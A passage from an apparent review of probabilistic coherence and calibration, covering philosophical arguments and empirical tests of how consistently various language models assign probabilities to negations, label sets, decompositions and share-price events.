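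Dawid thought that the theorem damaged the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster has to rule out long-run miscalibration however strong the evidence for it. Suppose a forecaster gave many days a 30% chance of rain, and it rained on only 20% of them. The sensible response is to read the next 30% as 20%. But the forecaster already knew this record when arriving at the latest 30%, so recalibrating it would give one event two probabilities on the same information, which is incoherent. Dawid also found it irrational to give probability zero to long-run miscalibration, which plainly can happen and is common enough in practice.

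Kadane accepted the theorem but not this conclusion. The distribution it assumes would require the forecaster to decide in advance how to respond to every possible future discovery, which no human could do. The theorem's claim is also about an infinite future, so no finite run of bad forecasts can contradict it. Dawid replied that a long enough run with a probability near zero should still cast doubt on the forecaster's distribution, although he could not state a clear rule for when to abandon it.

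Dawid thought the conflict was harmless for a statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because people use such systems tentatively and change them when they fail. The same applies to language models. A developer who recalibrates a model on labelled examples replaces one set of probabilities with another, which the theory of coherence allows.

### Van Fraassen's argument from calibration to the axioms

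Dawid started from coherence, but van Fraassen tried to derive the axioms of probability from calibration. He wanted to show that people who think probability is about frequencies can explain, without appealing to bets, why personal opinions should obey the axioms.

Van Fraassen treats an opinion as successful if it is calibrated, and as unreasonable if calibration is impossible from the outset. A probability of 0.7 for a single claim can never match the share of true claims, which is either 0 or 1 in a set of one. He therefore lets the forecaster imagine any number of further cases that would receive exactly the same probabilities. The opinion is reasonable if the imagined cases could turn out so that the frequencies come arbitrarily close to the probabilities.

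He proves that this is possible exactly when the probabilities obey the axioms. Probabilities of 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation match ten imagined cases in which the claim is true seven times. No set of imagined cases matches 0.7 and 0.6, because the shares of cases in which the claim and its negation are true must sum to 1. The gaps between the two probabilities and these shares therefore total at least 0.3, so one gap is at least 0.15, which is also the pair's arbitrage profit.

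The imagined cases all share one bundle of answers, so van Fraassen's requirement is that joint calibration be possible. His theorem is therefore consistent with Kato's email example, where the answer of 1/2 is calibrated only because it pools emails from different bundles. A developer who promises only marginal calibration can accept the theorem and still deny that the model's answers must be coherent.

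Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, argued against judging forecasts by their calibration. In the long run, calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, since each is almost certain of being calibrated. In the short run, it rewards hedging. Joyce later illustrated the problem with someone who has opinions only about a claim and its negation. Giving both 0.5 guarantees perfect pooled calibration, because exactly one of them is true. Giving the claim 0.6 and its negation 0.4 looks worse calibrated, even when the claim is true and both numbers are therefore closer to the truth. The example weakens van Fraassen's premise that calibration is what forecasters should aim for, but it doesn't affect his theorem, since 0.6 and 0.4 would be calibrated over a suitable set of imagined cases.

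Michael Caie's 2014 objection concerns claims whose truth depends on the forecaster's own probabilities. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains it with an imaginary forecaster, Annie, and a sentence that amounts to "Annie gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". If Annie gives it 0.3, it is true, and so is every similar sentence to which she gives 0.3. If she gives them all 0.8, they are all false. No probability can match the frequency, so van Fraassen's rule makes Annie unreasonable whatever she does, even though her probabilities can obey all the axioms. Caie argues that a rule nobody could follow cannot be a requirement of rationality. If Annie should instead come as close to calibration as she can, her best probabilities are in some cases incoherent.

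Mahtani suggests asking only whether the same probabilities could be calibrated if they belonged to someone else. Caie replies that this is the best way to rescue the argument, but that it is hard to see why the answer should matter. If calibration is a goal, what matters is how well calibrated Annie herself could be. The objection does not affect most questions people ask language models, such as whether a customer wants a refund, because the answer does not depend on the probability the model gives.

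### Calibration as a test of scores

In *Consequences of Calibration*, Williams and Pettigrew (2023) use calibration to choose a scoring rule rather than to judge forecasts directly. They start from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's remark that if a person thinks the same way about all yellow toadstools, the best degree of belief for that person to have that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of them that are unwholesome.

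They turn this into a test for scores. If a forecaster has to give every claim in a set the same probability, the score should be best when that probability equals the share of claims that are true. Suppose three of ten toadstools are unwholesome, and the forecaster gives each one a probability *q* of being unwholesome. The total squared error is 3(1 − *q*)² + 7*q*², which is smallest at *q* = 0.3, so the Brier score passes. The total absolute error is 4.2 at *q* = 0.3 but only 3 at *q* = 0, so absolute error fails.

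Williams and Pettigrew prove that a continuous score that adds up over claims passes the test exactly when it is proper. If *k* of *m* claims are true, the total score divided by *m* is the expected score of a forecaster whose actual probability is *k*/*m*. So if a score passes the test for every *k* and *m*, a forecaster does best by stating their actual probability whenever it is a fraction, and by continuity the same holds for all other probabilities. Predd and colleagues' theorem about coherent rivals then applies to every such score that passes.

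Joyce's example does not undermine this argument, because the test compares only forecasts that give every claim the same probability. It ranks 0.5 for both a claim and its negation above 0.6 for both, but does not compare these forecasts with 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation. The test also provides a reason to use proper scores that does not presuppose coherence. The accuracy argument needed such a reason to answer Hájek. Someone could still reject the assumption that scores add up over claims, and Caie points out that claims about the forecaster's own probabilities are a problem for arguments from accuracy too.

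## Tests on negations, exhaustive options and question formats

Psychologists test the coherence of people's probability judgments by asking about related events and checking whether the answers fit the rules of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave this kind of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2.

### Sums that should equal zero

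The test used 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold, and the rest concerned politics, the economy and technology. For each pair, the models wrote separate probabilities for each event, for both together, for at least one of them, and for each event without the other.

Some combinations of these numbers have to equal zero, including

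$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

and

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ but not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B).$$

In people's answers, the first combination, which adds two terms and subtracts two, averaged about zero, while the second, which adds two and subtracts one, came out above zero. Combinations with two more added terms than subtracted terms were about twice as far from zero as the second. The four models showed the same pattern. The larger model in each family came closer to zero, but none of the four was coherent.

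Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment. It assumes that people have coherent underlying probabilities but estimate them from a small number *N* of remembered or imagined cases. They then combine the result with a prior expectation centred on 0.5, whose strength is *β*. If the underlying probability is *θ*, the average answer is

$$\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

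With *N* = 10 and *β* = 1, an underlying probability of 0.2 becomes 0.25 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.75. Every answer includes the constant *β*/(*N* + 2*β*), here 1/12. These constants cancel when a combination adds as many terms as it subtracts, and each extra added term contributes an excess of 1/12.

The formula also implies that a model giving such distorted answers can pass a coherence test on negations but fail one with three exclusive and exhaustive options. On average, the probabilities of a claim and its negation still sum to 1, as 0.25 and 0.75 do, while those of the three options sum to 13/12, or about 1.08.

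In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), Costello and Watts attribute the same patterns in people to random errors in recall, without invoking a prior expectation. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the language models' answers fit both accounts. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because next-word prediction can be described as a form of Bayesian inference, but they concede that this description requires an assumption that may not strictly hold for tokens. Their explanation of why language models resemble people is therefore a conjecture.

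### Claims and their complements

Averages over 24 pairs are a poor measure of how often a model contradicts itself. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, counted failures on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o write claims of uncertain truth, such as one about the average IQ of left-handed people, and kept 517. For each claim, they added its complement, a more specific version and a more general one, and checked the results by hand. They tested seven models on 400 of the claims each, except GPT-4o, which they tested on 100.

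The table shows how often the sum of the written probabilities for a claim and its complement differed from 100% by more than a given amount.

| Model | More than 5 points | More than 10 points | More than 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 59% | 46% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 97% | 94% | 91% |

The first column is the least informative because a model that rounds both numbers to the nearest 5 can be off by 5 points through rounding alone. This rounding cannot explain errors of more than 15 points.

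Other ways of asking did not solve the problem. Step-by-step reasoning barely changed the average results. Freedman and Toni also had the models write arguments for and against each claim, rate their strength and combine the ratings. With this method, the share of errors above 15 points fell from 91% to 62% for Llama 3 but rose from 46% to 51% for GPT-4o.

The results for the specific and general versions are harder to interpret because the scoring counted equal probabilities as failures. GPT-4o gave the more specific claim a lower probability in only 66% of pairs, but a model that rounds its numbers might reasonably give 70% to two claims that differ only slightly.

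Both studies used verbalized probabilities. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) shows with a short proof why comparing the probabilities of the sentences themselves would not have been a fair test. The probabilities of all the strings a model could produce sum to 1, so if any string other than "It will rain" and "It will not rain" has a positive probability, those two must sum to less than 1. The proof doesn't apply to the first-token probabilities of "yes" and "no", because each question has its own distribution over answers.

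### Ten questions about one case

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of negations and exhaustive options, comparing Jev, TypeSafe's typed-decision model, with Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 cases, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from a medical paper support answering the paper's research question with yes, no or maybe.

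For each of the three labels *X*, they asked three yes/no questions: whether the label is *X*, whether it is not *X*, and whether it is one of the other two. The second and third questions describe the same event in different words. In a tenth question, they asked the model to choose among the three labels. All 3,360 requests to Jev cost less than eight cents.

The 160 cases gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

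| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Above 0.5 for both statements | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Below 0.5 for both statements | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |

Jev had the smallest average violation, but violations above 0.1 were less common in Qwen's verbalized probabilities. When these did occur, they tended to be large. A developer who can tolerate small gaps but not contradictions would care most about the last two rows, where Jev has 32 contradictory pairs and Qwen's verbalized probabilities have 57.

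Jev did worse with three options than with two. Its separate probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and the sum exceeded 1 in 159 of the 160 cases. Qwen's first-token probabilities summed to 0.71.

### Controls for noise, confidence and double negatives

Jev's answers to the same request vary slightly, and this alone would keep pairs from summing to exactly 1. Li and colleagues therefore sent Jev every request twice and measured how much each pair's sum changed. They divided the change by √2, because the difference between two independent noisy sums varies √2 times as much as one sum does. The result, 0.013, estimates the violation that a coherent system with Jev's noise would show. Jev's actual violation, 0.064, is about five times as large, and averaging the two rounds of answers only reduced it to 0.063.

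A more serious complication is that a model can look more coherent because it is more confident. If it gives a statement a probability near 0 and its negation one near 1, the two must sum to nearly 1. Answers of 0.01 and 0.98, for example, miss by only 0.01. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found that larger models seemed more coherent partly because they gave more extreme answers. *Latent Coherence* (2026) guards against this by using only questions whose correct probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

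Li and colleagues instead compared the 253 pairs in which Jev and Qwen gave the positive statement probabilities at most 0.10 apart. Jev's average violation was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257 with the first-token readout, so the difference was as large as before.

The labels "contradiction" and "negative" already express falsity, so "the label is not contradiction" is a double negative. Removing these labels raised Qwen's violation from 0.293 to 0.385, because Qwen was most coherent on them. The violation should have fallen if Qwen's errors came from misreading double negatives.

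These controls make it unlikely that Jev's lead over the first-token readout is an artefact, but the comparison covers only one general model, with its reasoning mode turned off. Li and colleagues also did not paraphrase the positive questions, so they cannot tell how much of each violation comes from negation and how much from any change of wording. An earlier audit they cite found that paraphrases of a topic question moved Jev's answers at least as much as negation did. In Li and colleagues' own data, Jev's probabilities for "not *X*" and "one of the other two labels" differed by 0.060 on average, about the size of its negation violation.

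A paraphrase control would help explain the incoherence but would not remove it, because sensitivity to wording is itself a form of incoherence.

### Where the errors come from

Exactly one of three labels applies in each case, so if a system's probabilities are coherent, those for the single labels must average 1/3 within each case and those for their complements 2/3. The averages by question form show where each system departs from these values.

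| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label *X*? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is the label not *X*? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is it one of the other two? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not tested |

Jev gives single labels too much probability, by 0.047 on average. A negation pair includes this excess once, while the sum over all three labels includes it three times, so Jev looks much worse on the second test. The Bayesian Sampler fits part of this pattern. With its constant set to 0.141 to match Jev's three-label total, the formula predicts 0.620 for "one of the other two", close to the observed 0.624. It predicts the same value for "not *X*", but Jev averages 0.674 there. It cannot explain Qwen's first-token probabilities, because they sum to less than 1.

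Qwen's first-token readout leans towards "no" on every form, and most strongly on complements. For the label "entailment", it gave an average of 0.11 to the statement that the label applies and only 0.42 to the statement that it does not. The word "not" is unlikely to be the main cause, because the wording "one of the other two" produced an even lower average without it. Some of the probabilities for that wording are less reliable, because "yes" and "no" together had less than 0.8 of the probability before rescaling in 30% of the first-token answers. Excluding those answers reduces the average violation for this form from 0.343 to 0.278.

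Jev's violations are also larger when its answers are less certain. They average 0.142 where its answer to the positive question is closest to 0.5 and 0.018 where that answer is most extreme, so someone using Jev could treat middling answers with more suspicion. By contrast, Qwen's first-token answers are nearly as incoherent when confident (0.272) as when uncertain (0.296).

### One model, two readouts

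Qwen's first-token and verbalized probabilities came from the same weights, cases and questions, but their errors differed in size and went in opposite directions. Jev's average violation is less than a quarter of Qwen's if the benchmark uses first-token probabilities, but about half if it uses verbalized ones.

Readouts can also disagree about the answer itself. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared a prompt for token probabilities with a prompt for verbalized probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions in African languages. The two prompts gave the same answer on only 73% of questions. Where both gave a usable answer, the calibration error was 0.561 for verbalized probabilities and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two were essentially equal. According to Kim and Kang, earlier comparisons of readouts reached conflicting conclusions, and the way researchers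 measure readouts can change which one looks better even when the answers are the same.

These differences may arise because a model computes a verbalized probability separately from its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered a model's internal activity at two points in the text. Changes at the token from which the model generates its answer had no detectable effect on the confidence it later wrote, while changes at a position just after the answer had large effects. The model in that experiment answered before it rated its confidence, but Li and colleagues' verbalized prompt requested only the two probabilities, so the same mechanism may not explain their results.

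### What a calibration report would have caught

Jev's average of 0.380 for single labels is a calibration error, since only a third of those statements are true. An ordinary calibration report on these yes/no questions would have shown it.

Jev's answers to the negated questions average 0.674, which is almost exactly right, but only because they were 0.029 too high on the sentence pairs and 0.029 too low on the medical questions. A report on these questions could therefore easily have failed to show a problem. A report on the choice question could not have shown the excess for single labels, because the probabilities for that question always sum to 1 and so average 1/3. It could still have shown other errors, such as overconfidence in the favoured label.

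Qwen's verbalized probabilities for single labels averaged 0.342, which also looks nearly perfect, but the same readout gave more than 0.5 to both a statement and its negation in 47 of 480 pairs. The sums of the two probabilities in each negation pair differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. When the cases are pooled so that sums above 1 offset sums below 1, the difference falls to 0.054, which means that more than half of the incoherence cancels out.

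### Yes/no questions and lists of options

The probability of a label depended on whether the model answered a yes/no question about that label or chose among all three. The average difference between the two formats was 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen's first-token readout. Rescaling the three yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 changed the average difference to 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), choice questions were right 85.4% of the time, compared with 78.5% for picking the option with the highest yes/no probability from the same list, even with every tie counted in Jev's favour. But the choice probabilities depended on which other options were listed, while the ratios between the yes/no probabilities hardly changed when the list grew to as many as 128 options. A company that expects to add categories later might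 accept the lower accuracy for that stability.

The comparison tests coherence only when exactly one option can be right. In an example from *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), answering a question required two passages, but the model concentrated its choice probabilities on one. Yes/no probabilities near 1 for both passages would have been correct and consistent with those choice probabilities.

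### Broad categories and finer labels

Another check is to split a longer list into categories. The probability of each category should equal the sum of the probabilities of its finer labels. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested this on three data sets: 500 questions sorted by the kind of answer they require (TREC), and two sets of 1,000 requests to virtual assistants (MASSIVE and CLINC150). Jev chose once among the broad categories and once among all the finer labels, which numbered between 50 and 150.

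The probabilities for broad categories and finer labels were often inconsistent. For the question "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?", Jev gave 0.71 to the broad category "numeric", but about 0.83 to "distance" when it chose among the finer labels. Distance is one kind of numeric answer in this scheme, so it cannot be more probable than the whole category.

Joy measured the disagreement as the share of probability that would have to move between categories for the two sets of answers to agree. The table also gives this measure for the finer labels when Joy reordered the options or repeated the request, based on 30 examples per data set.

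| Jev | TREC | MASSIVE | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between categories and finer labels | 0.219 | 0.257 | 0.349 |
| Change after reordering the options | 0.168 | 0.069 | 0.062 |
| Change after repeating the request | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Calibration error, finer labels | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Calibration error, broad categories | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

On CLINC150, Jev's probabilities for the finer labels had a calibration error of only 0.020, and its choices were 91.0% accurate. A user who saw only those figures would not know that the probabilities disagreed so much with Jev's answers about categories. In this case, testing the second format's calibration would have helped, since its error was 0.137.

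The category names may explain the large disagreement as much as Jev's handling of probabilities does. When a customer asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave "pay bill" a probability of 1.00 but gave 0 to "banking", the data set's category for that label. It gave a higher probability to "utility", which is a sensible reading of the word. Li and colleagues defined their labels in every question, whereas Joy's broad-category questions gave only the category names, without listing the finer labels in each. Joy therefore treats the results as a measure of whether software can combine the answers, and makes no claim about the model's beliefs.

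Joy multiplied each category's probability by the probability of each finer label within it, then chose the label with the highest product. This lowered Jev's accuracy on CLINC150 from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised the accuracy of Laya, a small open model, from 23.1% to 44.4%. Laya's disagreements between categories and finer labels were larger than Jev's on all three data sets, so the size of a disagreement does not indicate which set of answers to trust.

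### GPT-5 and the complement rule

GPT-5 did far better than any of these systems on a test that Li and colleagues cite. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) repeated a psychology experiment about the 2020 US presidential election. They ran 553 sessions, and in each they gave GPT-5 the age, sex, education and home state of one of the original participants. GPT-5 gave whole-number probabilities for Donald Trump and for Joe Biden to win each of three states, then answered questions about combinations of results.

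The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for the human participants. Every answer was a whole percentage, so at most about seven of GPT-5's 1,659 pairs can have failed to add up to 1. On average it put Trump 82 points ahead in Missouri and 39 points behind in Michigan, so it was not meeting the rule by always answering 50%. The complement results were no worse when the researchers asked about unnamed candidates in 2028, so they did not depend on information about who had won.

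However, the design made the rule easy to follow. The six questions about single states came first, and GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers. When it gave a probability for Biden in Ohio after one for Trump, it could still see the earlier number and subtract it from 100. Jev and Qwen answered every question in a separate request. The result shows that GPT-5 can keep two answers consistent within one conversation, but not whether it would do so across separate conversations.

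"Biden wins Ohio" is also not worded as a negation, so the study did not test the wording that gave Qwen trouble. With only two candidates, it also did not ask GPT-5 to divide probability among three or more separate options in the same state. GPT-5 did not succeed on every rule, however. In 18.8% of its answers about two results both happening, it gave the combination a higher probability than at least one of the results alone.

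Imannezhad and colleagues argue that visible earlier answers should have little effect on coherence, because coherence depends on how a model generates its probabilities. They did not vary the number of visible answers, so their data cannot show whether this is true.

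## Tests that break a question into parts

A model passes a negation test if the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation add up to one. Decomposition tests are more demanding because the model's answers about the parts of a question have to combine into its answer about the whole. Software that splits a hard question into easier ones depends on this agreement.

The simplest decomposition test merges two answer options. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) gave typed-decision models 1,050 multiple-choice questions about images, then repeated them with some options joined by "or". A joined option's probability should equal the sum of its members' probabilities. Asked where a guitar was in relation to a dog, the smallest model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98, but gave only 0.31 to the option that joined "upper left" and "bottom right".

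This model gave 3,427 joined options probabilities that were, on average, 11.5 percentage points below the sum of their members' probabilities. It gave 31% of the joined options at least 5 points less than their most likely member. The largest model's average shortfall was 5.4 points. Li and colleagues found similar shortfalls on yes/no questions about text: 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen's first-token readout. Adding up the probabilities of the options in Noh and colleagues' questions would not reveal these shortfalls, because a typed-decision model's probabilities for any list of options sum to one by construction.

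### Inferring a hidden cause

In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash tested whether a model's probabilities obey the law of total probability when it has to infer a cause from evidence. LawZero's Scientist AI, a proposed system that would average over possible explanations, depends on this kind of coherence.

One item is the question of whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. According to the prompt, 30% of such claims are true, 65% of news sources are careful, and careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt also lists how often each source has been right before. One source, whose five checked reports were all correct, reports that the plant will close. Two others, including the *Vigoum Gazette*, report that it will not.

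The prompt does not reveal whether the *Gazette* is careful. From its record and the current reports, the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. If it is careful, its report deserves more weight and the probability of closure is 0.114. If it is careless, the probability is 0.374. The law of total probability combines these numbers:

$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307.$$

Potash asked for the five probabilities in five separate conversations, so the model could not see one answer while giving another. The test compares the direct answer, $\hat P(X)$, with the answer *D* that the other four imply. The difference between them in log-odds is the residual,

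$$r=\ln\frac{\hat P(X)}{1-\hat P(X)}-\ln\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

Suppose a model gets all four parts right, so that *D* is 0.307, but answers 0.35 when asked directly. The log-odds are −0.814 and −0.619, so the residual is +0.195. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. Log-odds magnify differences near 0 and 1, so a change from 1% to 2% is about as large in log-odds as a change from 33% to 50%.

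Potash wrote four families of items.

| Family | What the prompt contains | What the parts depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Reports on a claim, and each source's record | Whether one source is careful |
| Diagnosis | An inspection log, and the symptoms of three faults | Which fault is present |
| Linked claims | Reports on several sub-claims that must all be true | Whether the linking sub-claim is true, or whether a source is careful |
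| Causal | Counts of outcomes under two treatments | A third factor that affects both treatment and outcome |

The linked claims come from HoVer, a data set of claims that each take several facts to verify. Potash used Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the models tested, to split the claims into parts and replace the real names with invented ones, so that no model could answer from memory. In one item, a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes an author who writes about the Cold War, among other subjects. The whole claim is false if the publisher does not publish the author, so only one term of the sum remains. That link has probability 0.487, and the whole claim has probability 0.939 if the link holds, so the product is about 0.46.

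Except in the causal family, some items state every probability and others use only words such as "usually". Potash generated all the items from known numbers, so each question has an exact answer even when the prompt is vague.

### A battery example with real answers

One item in the causal family describes 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians chose whether to charge each battery slowly or fast. Of the 196 they charged slowly, 132 (67.35%) kept more than 80% of their capacity. But 139 of those 196 came from the older line, where 79.1% of the slowly charged batteries kept that much capacity, compared with 38.6% from the newer line. The question is how likely a randomly chosen battery, from either line, would be to keep more than 80% of its capacity if technicians charged it slowly. The older line made 54% of all the batteries, so the answer is 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 =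 0.605.

DeepSeek V4-Pro gave every part correctly, but its direct answer was 0.6735, which is the share among the batteries that technicians actually charged slowly, without correcting for the production line. The residual is 0.724 − 0.426, or about +0.30. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, made the same mistake about fast charging on the same item. All other residuals in the causal family were 0.01 or less. In both cases the model could do each step but did not take the steps when it answered directly.

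### Results for seven models

The table gives the average size of the residual over the 90 items with a cause to infer, the average gap in percentage points between the direct and rebuilt answers, and how much reasoning text the models wrote before each answer.

| Model | Mean residual (95% interval) | Gap in points | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 (0.06–0.11) | 1.5 | 400 |
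| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 (0.07–0.17) | 1.9 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 (0.10–0.21) | 2.1 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 (0.15–0.27) | 3.0 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 (0.19–0.34) | 3.5 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 (0.20–0.33) | 4.9 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 (0.27–0.49) | 6.1 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did significantly better than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but the data are not sufficient to rank the top two or the bottom three. An average gap of under two points is small enough for many uses, but that average includes a few large errors. The median gap for GPT-6.1 Sol was only 0.3 points.

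More reasoning was not associated with smaller residuals. The two most coherent models wrote the least, but the seven models differ in many other ways, and Potash could not give them all the same reasoning setting. A better comparison is within each model, across different wordings of the same question, since some wordings happened to elicit more reasoning than others. For every model, the correlation between the amount of reasoning and the size of the residual was close to zero, between −0.08 and +0.13. These correlations cover only natural variation in length. Potash did not test whether changing a model's reasoning setting changed its coherence.

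### Wording noise and persistent incoherence

A residual can arise because the model's answers shift with the wording, making the residual sometimes positive and sometimes negative, or because its judgments disagree in the same direction however the question is phrased. To tell these apart, Potash worded 57 of the items, which contain 83 decompositions, in three ways: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

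If the residuals for one decomposition are −0.4, 0 and +0.4, they average zero, and the problem is instability. If all three are +0.3, the problem is persistent. An average of three noisy numbers is rarely exactly zero, however, so Potash subtracts the part that noise alone would leave:

$$(\text{persistent residual})^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}.$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the average of the three residuals for decomposition *i*, and $\hat\sigma$ is the typical variation between wordings. The correction matters because GLM's noise is 0.53, which would typically put its three-wording averages about 0.53/√3, or 0.31, away from zero even if its underlying judgments were perfectly coherent.

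| Model | Wording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

The intervals exclude zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, though at a much lower level for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual of 0.26, but averaging answers to several wordings should remove much of GLM's incoherence, while Gemini's answers would remain inconsistent. DeepSeek is nearly exact on most items, with a median residual of 0.013, but consistently wrong on a few.

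The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is zero, but its interval reaches 0.14, well above GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate of 0.08, so the result does not show that Claude Opus 5.5's judgments are coherent. Potash detected persistent incoherence in GPT-6.1 Sol partly because that model's answers vary so little that even a small disagreement is detectable.

Potash asked each question only once per wording, so the noise figures combine variation caused by changes in wording with variation that would have appeared even if the wording had stayed the same. The persistent part of the residuals may also depend on phrasing. Every question about a hypothetical case began with "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check", and a model that handles this opening badly would produce residuals that another phrasing might remove.

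A single correction for each model would not help much, because most of the disagreement between direct and rebuilt answers varies from item to item. Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.14 higher than its rebuilt ones, and Gemini's averaged 0.11 lower, but these averages account for only a small part of the persistent residuals. On the linked claims, a direct answer that is too high fits the familiar tendency to overrate the chance that several things are all true. Gemini erred in the opposite direction on the same items, so language models do not all share this tendency.

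### Which items cause trouble

The next table gives the smallest and largest mean residual among the seven models for each kind of item.

| Items | Decompositions | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, all numbers given | 5 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Sources, all numbers given | 5 | 0.000 | 0.055 |
| Diagnosis, in words | 20 | 0.044 | 0.275 |
| Sources, in words | 20 | 0.078 | 0.382 |
| Linked claims, all numbers given | 40 | 0.012 | 0.376 |
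| Linked claims, in words | 40 | 0.164 | 0.798 |

In the first two rows the problem is a calculation, and the residuals are close to zero. The same models can therefore apply the law of total probability when the prompt gives them the inputs.

Vague language explains only part of the difficulty. Six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on the diagnosis items in words, which also require turning "usually" into a number. Linked claims are harder even when every number is stated. Haiku's mean residual on those items was 0.376, and DeepSeek's persistent residual was larger on fully specified items (0.36) than on items in words (0.19). The difficulty seems to grow with the number of uncertain things the model has to track at once, though Potash did not vary that number separately.

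The samples are small. The first two rows are based on five decompositions each, and the intervals around DeepSeek's two figures are wide and overlap (0.04–0.57 and 0.00–0.31). The ordering of the best and worst models is fairly secure, but the pattern for any one model on any one kind of item is only suggestive.

### Fourteen questions about a share price

Andrews and Sarkar used questions with no hidden cause. They drew 50 trading days from the last months of 2025 and two random shares for each day, making 100 stock-days. They gave the model the share's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, without the company's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges form 14 events: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples. The model gave each event a probability to four decimal places, in a separate session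 for each event.

The researchers computed the arbitrage profit from all 14 answers, which tests every rule that links them. The mean profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The profit equals the largest change to any single answer required to make the set coherent, so GPT-OSS-120B's worst answer for a stock-day was on average about 0.2 percentage points away from coherence, and Mistral's about 20. With so many questions per model, the difference in mean profit was clearly larger than chance would explain in 101 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models.

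GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were slightly incoherent. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005, but the profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six.

The method also works for events far in the future. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about the return on a single day two, five or ten years later, assuming the company was still listed. The mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times the mean for the next day.

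### Questions that link stocks and days

The researchers then asked GPT-OSS-120B about pairs of shares. Besides the 14 questions about each share, they asked for the probability of each of the 16 combinations of outcomes, such as share A falling sharply while share B rises slightly. Adding these questions raised the mean profit by 0.0024. Adding questions that linked returns on different days also raised it.

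Some increase was inevitable, because extra questions can only raise the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions, each containing the four ranges for share A and four joint events.

- In a **linked** set, the joint events divided one of A's ranges by where B landed. Their four probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range.
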